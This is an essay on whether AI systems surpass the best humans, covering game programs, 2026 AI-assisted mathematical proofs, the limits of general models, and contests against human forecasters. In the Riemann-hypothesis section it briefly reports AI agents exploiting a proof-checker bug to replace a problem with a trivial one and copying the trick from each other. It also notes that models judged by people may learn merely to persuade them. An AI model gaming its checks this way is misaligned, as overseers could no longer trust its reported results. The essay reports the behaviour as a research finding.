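| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years, to 2006 | still improving in 2026 |
| Go | up to 19 years | more than 30 years, to 2017 | still improving in 2020 |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years, to high professional level | still improving in 2020 |
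| ImageNet photographs | more than 14 years | 3 years, from untrained to trained human | still improving in 2020 |

In four of the five tasks, AI took decades to cross the human range. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's scale, which places a dull person and Einstein almost side by side, at least if distance on the scale is supposed to predict how long progress takes. The photograph test fits the scale better.

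If the best human level were a natural barrier, chess programs should have improved more slowly as they approached it. The Swedish ratings of these programs are the best data for checking this. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* notes that the list starts in 1984 with a program rated 1631.

| Period | Top rating on the Swedish list | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 points |
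| 2006–2008 | 2902 to 3238 | about 150 points |
| 2008–2020 | 3238 to 3558 | 27 points |

Programs improved fastest just after they passed the best people. Progress slowed later, but by then the top program was about 350 points above Carlsen's peak. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found the record fairly regular up to 2018 except for a jump in 2008, which it equates to four years of ordinary progress. Faster test computers may have contributed to that jump. Nothing in the ratings marks the point where programs overtook people.

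### Learning Go without human games

Chess programmers of the 1990s built human knowledge into their programs, and the first version of AlphaGo learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started from random moves and the rules of Go. It learned in a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
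2. A search uses these guesses to explore the most promising sequences of moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays against itself, using the moves the search recommends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the search's choices and to the results of the games.
5. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

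No step in the loop uses human play, so nothing in it makes progress stop at the human level. The program rediscovered many standard opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them for alternatives it found stronger.

An earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against that version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would win more than half. A score of 89% corresponds to an Elo lead of about 363 points, and a score of 11% to a deficit of the same size, so AlphaGo Zero would be level with Ke Jie even if the May version would have scored only 11% against him.

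AlphaGo Zero passed every human player within days of starting to train, whereas earlier Go programs had needed more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill. People spent those 30 years finding a good method and building fast enough computers, so the period is a poor guide to how long a program takes to cross the human range once such a method exists.

### Where there is little or no room above people

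In some tasks, the best people are already close to the limit. The draughts champion Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games in a career of more than 40 years. In 1994 he drew the first six games of a match against the program Chinook, then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. In 2007 Chinook's developers "weakly solved" the game by finding a strategy that guarantees either player at least a draw from the starting position.

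A perfect player therefore couldn't do much better against Tinsley than Chinook did. If it won 2 games in 100 and drew the other 98, it would score 51%, a lead of only 7 Elo points. Greater intelligence couldn't make that lead much larger unless Tinsley made more mistakes. A player that never loses could still improve against weaker opponents, since it may miss chances to win.

Reading handwritten digits has a similar limit. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Less than one percentage point of improvement remains, although going from 99% to 99.99% would cut mistakes by a factor of 100. That gain might matter to a bank that reads millions of cheques, but someone sorting a few letters wouldn't notice it.

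Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where a system keeps improving but becomes no more useful. A voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. Competition can instead make a small improvement very useful. For example, a trading program only slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit.

Chess endgames show much more room for improvement on human play. An endgame table lists every position with a small number of pieces. A computer starts with the checkmate positions and works backwards, marking each earlier position as a win, a draw or a loss with best play. Tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, so we can compare human play in these positions with perfect play.

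Even grandmasters play some chess endgames badly. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used an early endgame table to defend with a king and rook against a king and queen. Experts considered this an easy win for the queen, but the American grandmaster Walter Browne failed to win within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. He studied the endgame, tried again, and won on the last permitted move.

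*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used tables of perfect play for chess positions with up to six pieces to check moves from a large number of real games. Both grandmasters and amateurs threw away wins and draws, and the difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 549 perfect moves to force checkmate, and nobody plays such an endgame by following general principles.

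Draughts and chess are both board games with simple rules, but the best human players were near the limit of possible play in draughts and far from it in chess. So knowing that a task has a ceiling doesn't tell us whether people have reached it.

### What people learned from superhuman programs

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn from superhuman Go programs, as they could do very little if the programs' play were beyond human understanding. The study examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, a superhuman program compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice.

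The quality of human moves in Go changed little for decades, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that were not in earlier recorded games, and these new moves got better. So the best players of 2015 had not reached the human limit at Go, even though people had studied the game for centuries.

The study can't fully separate understanding from imitation. Professionals now train with programs similar to the one that scored their moves, so a player who memorised a program's usual openings would score well without knowing why they work. Given the timing, the programs probably caused the improvement, but there was no comparable group of professionals without access to them.

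In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters particular ideas from AlphaZero. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that distinguished lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of the program choose better moves, and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds.

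All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often after the lesson. But the study had only four players and no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The method also selected ideas that were easy to teach, so it can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

These results give some support to Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine understands, but the best players still lose to the programs they learn from. AI Impacts notes that Carlsen's record rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, so the human score in the comparison already includes some help from machines.

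### Superhuman on average, beatable in places

Elo ratings treat strength as a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Grace's reasoning about Ke Jie relies on this assumption, and there has since been an exception in Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program whose design builds on AlphaGo Zero's. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but its general play was so weak that amateurs could beat it. No set of three ratings can describe this cycle, in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs.

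The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, a mistake an ordinary club player would avoid. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled amateur learned to use it without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but this didn't remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including more training on such examples and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three.

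KataGo is still superhuman in the usual sense, since it beats the best human players in normal play. But it was worse than an amateur in one type of position, a weakness that millions of ordinary games had not exposed. A definition of ASI that requires AI to surpass humans in a whole field has to specify whether a good average is enough. This matters more in fields where an opponent can look for weaknesses, such as computer security.

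The comparison is slightly biased against the machine. People might have similar weaknesses that no one has found, because nobody can make a human champion play millions of games against an opponent that is searching for a blind spot. A champion who lost to a trick would probably learn to avoid it after a few games, so people's advantage may be how quickly they recover from a surprise.

### Why games are an easy case

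Games suit machines unusually well because the rules are fixed, the result is exact and another game takes almost no effort to run. By November 2026, volunteers for the chess program Stockfish had used more than 20,900 years of processor time to play over 10.3 billion test games. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would finish about 219,000, so Stockfish's developers have been able to learn from about 47,000 times as many.

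A diplomat can't replay the same negotiation a billion times, and a surgeon can't practise on patients at random until something works. Feedback in these fields is also slow and hard to interpret, since a patient may recover despite a poor operation. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence that a similar method would soon surpass the best diplomats, but better evidence that it would do so in work a computer can check, such as formal proofs in mathematics.

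## General AI systems compared with the best human experts

In 2026, general AI systems overtook people in mathematics. Between May and November, large language models settled four problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which can only play Go, these models also write software, translate and answer medical questions.

| Problem | Open since | Outcome in 2026 | How people checked it |
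|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | false | nine mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | false in three or more dimensions | a short calculation |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | true | proof-checking software |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | true | proof-checking software |

### Four results in mathematics

Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. In 1946, Erdős showed that large grids have slightly more if they are scaled so that more of their distances equal one unit, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this, so for some fixed ε above zero, there are arrangements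 of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit.

Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The essay *Who verifies the verifier?* describes them reading a hundred-page argument over a weekend, and argues that this kind of checking won't scale because AI can produce far more plausible proofs than experts have time to check.

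The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, it limits the error in a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. At a trillion, the error can be at most about 1.1 million, and for larger numbers the limit grows only a little faster than their square root. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates this by 38,263.

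On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is much stricter than asking another AI model whether an argument looks convincing. According to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof has 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

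The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds:

1. Lean's main mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the library's statement.
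4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code has 175,187 modules and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The third check guards against a trick that AI systems have already used. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick.

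Nobody yet has a readable account of why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading the code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 12 years.

Claude also did not produce the proof alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution was probably decisive, since generations of excellent mathematicians had failed without such a model, but the fair comparison is between a mathematician with Claude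 and mathematicians without it.

The other two results were easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a rule uses polynomials to move every point of a space, and passes a certain local test everywhere, then another polynomial rule can undo it. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a rule that passes the test but can't be undone. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify.

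The local smoothing conjecture limits how sharply waves can focus. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published a proof of the conjecture that its models had found on 18 October, along with a Lean version they completed a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

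### Physics and programming

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. A world expert would typically need up to about a day for each. The examiners first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions, so the experts seem to have made more errors on these problems than the model did.

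Because there were only 50 problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. More importantly, every problem was well defined. A physicist had already done what is often the harder part of research, deciding what was worth calculating and which theory to use.

In programming, the clearest comparison is the 2025 ICPC, the leading contest for university teams. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). This compares the system with students, not with the best programmers of any age. Because the system solved every problem, the result also doesn't show how much harder the problems would have to be for it to fail.

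AI's clearest advantage on larger projects is speed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. However, a translation needs few new ideas, and engineers can check the new program against the old one.

### Where the same systems fall short

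*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

Random slips could explain a drop of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time. People slip too, so a fair comparison needs their scores under the same rule. But even a small error rate matters in long tasks. A system that never corrects its mistakes will complete a 100-step job only about 5% of the time if each step has a 97% chance of success.

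Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Bengio and colleagues had reported similarly jagged capabilities in February 2026. Leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in longer work.

Controlling a body is harder still. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models built for robots do better on narrow jobs. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. Morris and colleagues left physical work out of their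 definition of AGI, so weakness at physical tasks would not count against a system on their scale, but it would under any definition that includes all human activity.

The most informative shortfall is in ordinary research work, which language models are supposed to be good at. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person two to four hours and that its researchers had given to AI agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

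These percentages depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, the figures understate progress. Still, the company can't rely on its models to finish half a day's work, even though they can prove famous conjectures.

The historian Benjamin Breen suggests an explanation in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026). After using the latest models on unsolved historical problems, such as decoding seventeenth-century letters, he concluded that the models do best when people have already identified the problem, the data are digital and, above all, someone can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Mathematics meets all three conditions, while much everyday work meets none.

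### Better ideas or more attempts

A machine can set a record without having a better idea than people. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how many independent fractional solutions it has. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The central idea came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and the machines made it possible to search much further with it.

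Search is powerful when a computer can recognise success. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% with 1,000 attempts and 99% with 5,000. A proof checker can then find a correct proof among the thousands of wrong ones, so a person doesn't have to read them all.

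Not all the mathematical results look like this. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the unit distance result a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan said the model had introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

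The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Its length suggests that an enormous working memory helped, but a clumsy proof of a simple idea can also be very long. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If the machine has better ideas | If it relies on speed, memory and many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts behind each success | few | hundreds or thousands |
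| Results with one attempt and a small compute budget | still good | much worse |
| A newer model with the same budget | solves many more problems | solves few more |
| What mathematicians find in the proof | a concept they can use elsewhere | long calculations and many separate cases |
| People with the same search software and years to use it | still fail | eventually catch up |

AI companies could supply the first three most easily, by publishing every problem their models attempted and the compute used on each. The record would have to include failures, because famous successes alone don't show how often the models fail.

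Both explanations can be true. A better mathematician needs fewer attempts, and someone who can make many attempts will sometimes find a better idea. But how much each explanation contributes matters for fields such as surgery and diplomacy, where better ideas would help but a machine can't make thousands of attempts.

### The abstraction barrier

Some researchers suspect that machines trained on human concepts can't form new ones, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Language models learned about force and causality from human writing rather than by working out these concepts from observations. If they can get concepts only this way, their advantage over people might come entirely from speed and memory. Each system might then stall near human level, although large groups of them could still achieve more than people.

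The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, whose *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) is mainly about consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A physical process, such as a changing voltage, contains no symbols by itself.
2. Something has to divide it into meaningful states, for example by treating one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1.
3. Only an agent that has experiences can do this.
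4. So a computer can manipulate concepts that people give it, but it can't create concepts itself.

The third step is doubtful. A program that classifies stars from measurements may find a grouping that predicts their behaviour better than any astronomer's. The grouping is useful whether or not the program experiences anything. A critic could say that it becomes a concept only when an astronomer interprets it, but that objection is about the definition of a concept and wouldn't limit what machines can achieve. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also notes that Lerchner's framework doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, so it need not rule out concept-forming machines of some other kind.

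*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. Zahavy distinguishes induction (finding a rule that fits many examples), deduction (working out what follows from a rule), and abduction (inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling). Einstein had very little data when he developed general relativity, so he could not have reached its starting assumptions by induction, and deduction can't produce assumptions at all. Zahavy thinks a language model could have done the deductions if someone had supplied the assumptions, but that its structure prevents it from inventing them. To remedy this, he proposes giving AI a realistic internal model of the physical world.

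### Models trained only on old texts

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with no science from Newton's time or later. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis has proposed an easier test, in which a model that knows only what people knew in 1911 tries to discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

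Several teams built models of this kind in 2026, though with cut-offs much later than Newton's time. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. He then described to it experiments that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. Zhang reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but did not connect the phenomena. Hla also released *GPT-1905*, a version trained on about 40 billion tokens with a later cut-off.

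In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that learned only from text published before 1931. They plan to test whether talkie can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter and the Turing machine. In an early experiment, they showed it a few short programs in Python and gave it 100 chances at each new problem. It solved some of them, although its training texts predate digital computers. Because the examples gave it the concept of a program, the experiment tests how well it can pick up an unfamiliar system of rules rather than invent one.

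Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Zhang reports that Talkie sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s, and that old documents often have wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cut-off may reveal a leak. The alternative of telling a current model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

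The failures so far are weak evidence for a barrier, because the models are small. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens, while leading models learn from many trillions. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's developers estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to match GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Present-day models of that size can't make discoveries in physics either. Far less text survives from before Newton, so nobody can run the original thought experiment as Genewein and colleagues describe it.

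The human standard is also unusually high. Thousands of physicists in 1905 had read the same papers as Einstein and did not discover relativity, so a model that failed to discover it would match nearly all of them. A single clean success would be strong evidence against the barrier. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful version, in which an expert committee picks a historical breakthrough and gives the system only what people knew beforehand.

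Mullainathan and his colleagues avoided the problem of old texts by showing an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that the model learned something about the orbits but never found the law of gravity, and instead produced a different wrong law for each system. This is better evidence for the barrier, since the data contained everything needed to find the law, but it concerns one model of orbits rather than the large general systems that proved the theorems.

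### What the proofs mean for the barrier

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that a language model's knowledge is "strictly confined" within a boundary set by its training data. The mathematical results refute this strongest version of the hypothesis. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis or disproved the unit distance conjecture when the models' training data were written, so the models went beyond what people knew. The paper's argument is more convincing for measurements, because a model has no access to the result of an experiment that nobody has done, but people have the same limit.

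A weaker version of the argument still holds, because none of the four results required a system to invent a concept like force from raw observations. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, so every concept in it reduces to ones that people supplied. But the same is true of most human mathematics, which also defines new concepts from older ones, so this can't show that the proof contains no new ideas. Mathematicians will have to study the proof to find out whether it does.

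The patterns that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero's chess suggest that machines can form concepts they did not learn from people, at least in games. Whether they can do so in physics or biology is still unknown.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) suggests that a model can make a discovery only by producing statements absent from its training data, and that many such statements are false. The paper estimates the scope for these statements from the number of facts that occur only once in the data. On this view, mathematics suits such models partly because a proof checker can separate discoveries from mistakes.

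### Why human text need not cap a system at human level

If there is no barrier to new concepts, a system trained to predict human writing still isn't necessarily limited to writing only as well as people do, for several reasons.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a book prints the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The author could have chosen the two primes and multiplied them, but a model predicting the factors must factor the number, which is harder. Similarly, a scientist can write down a result after seeing it, while a model predicting the result has to understand the experiment.

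A model can also combine many people's knowledge. If five experts each answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be more accurate than any of them. Experts often share the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. But no person can read the literature of every field, so researchers in one field may not know about a method from another that they need.

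Developers no longer train models only by imitation. They also reward models for correct answers and train new models on the best answers of older ones, as with AlphaZero. When a computer checks the answers, a model can be rewarded for a proof that no person could have written. When people judge the answers, the model may learn to produce whatever persuades them, including answers that repeat their errors.

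### Which of the four claims hold

General AI systems, like specialised ones, can surpass the best humans in some fields. They have solved mathematics problems that the best specialists could not, and they match or beat experts at well-defined physics calculations.

The third claim, that the margin can be large, holds for speed and cost. AI can do a calculation that takes an expert most of a day for a few dollars. The margin in depth of thought is harder to judge. The Riemann hypothesis comes closest to the DeepMind standard of beating large groups of experts over many years, since mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years. However, they never worked as one coordinated group, and one of them helped Claude. Other famous problems remain unsolved. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems.

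The results provide little evidence about the fourth claim, that a large margin would matter in practice. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, so confirming it makes those theorems certain but changes few practical calculations.

The second claim, that one system can surpass the best humans in virtually all fields, is not yet true. The best systems are still unreliable at perception, physical work and ordinary research tasks, which are too large a part of human activity to count as minor exceptions. The successes also came from different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-6 Astra did the physics calculations. Nobody has tested a single system on all of these tasks, let alone in every field where people have expertise.

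## Trials in forecasting and persuasion, where more intelligence may add little

Even a machine that outdid everyone at everything would matter little if people were already close to the best possible performance at the tasks they care about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world in the way electricity and the internet did, without leaving people far behind. Their argument about human ability runs roughly as follows:

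1. People extend their abilities with tools and shared knowledge, so biology doesn't tightly limit what they can achieve.
2. Chess is unusual. In few real tasks do human limitations matter so much that a machine can pull far ahead.
3. In many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and no amount of intelligence removes it.
4. Trained people are already near that limit, so AI can't do much better.

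On a podcast from EFF, a digital rights group, Narayanan said that what limits human performance is "our state of knowledge of the world".

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reproduces both predictions in full. A bot that beats the average person, or a single expert, would not refute either prediction. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence has already falsified the predictions or soon will.

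The 2026 results in mathematics weaken the second step in at least one field, because mathematicians had tools, shared knowledge and 167 years, and still had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan's remark about knowledge can also support the opposite conclusion, because if knowledge is what limits people, a machine that produced it faster would matter a great deal.

### Barak and Edelman on long-range plans

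In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may come to process information far better than people do, but expect this to help less as plans get longer. Forecasts of complicated events, like weather forecasts, become less accurate further into the future, until a sophisticated method is no better than a simple rule. They therefore expect AI to have a large advantage over humans as an engineer but little or none as a chief executive.

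They also disagree with the usual comparison. They think a company run entirely by AI should be compared with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, because the AI engineers would supply most of the same benefits.

Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, while heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 but earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 in the same data, so scores rise with company size. Companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and many high scorers may prefer medicine.

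The argument is strongest against plans that someone has to set years in advance. A planner who can change course every week only needs to plan the next few weeks well each time. Chess programs win this way, without calculating from the opening to the end of the game.

### How forecasters keep score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

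Chance alone keeps even a perfect forecaster above zero. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part is noise that nobody could predict, and the second is the forecaster's error. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. An error of ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only about 5%, so contests need many questions to separate good forecasters from excellent ones.

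### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) tests AI systems on 1,000 questions about events that have not yet happened, so no system can have read the answers. On 200 of those questions, the best language model did clearly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock made famous.

The gap then narrowed. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. If superforecasters always gave the true probability, a model that always missed it by 14 percentage points would produce the same 0.020 gap. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

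AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the results no longer showed a clear difference between several systems and superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, makes forecasts with several models and combines them with another. Seventeen systems also ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard of questions about published data, such as economic statistics. These questions suit machines because a good answer depends mostly on looking up past figures.

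Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new machines with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment for the delay gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A more serious problem affects the questions that come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The systems receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than this price. With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would appear to beat the price by chance, and none did better than it once the analysis allowed for luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters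 came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may therefore show that both stay close to the market, and reveal little about how well either would do without it.

### Professionals against bots in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a live contest that avoids the old human baseline. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the site combines each group's answers into a team forecast. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals', and −1 means about 1% lower.

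| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) describes the summer gap as far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. When everyone competed individually, the professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

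A contest with 99 questions could easily miss a real lead. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, it can reliably detect only leads of about five points or more. Detecting a one-point lead would take about 2,600 questions.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, provides similar evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer competition and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville is a forecaster who had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete, and he now works with an AI forecasting company. Rankings in this competition can mislead because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot placed 33rd of 1,130 participants in the spring cup, within the top 3%, but it also placed 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the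 questions.

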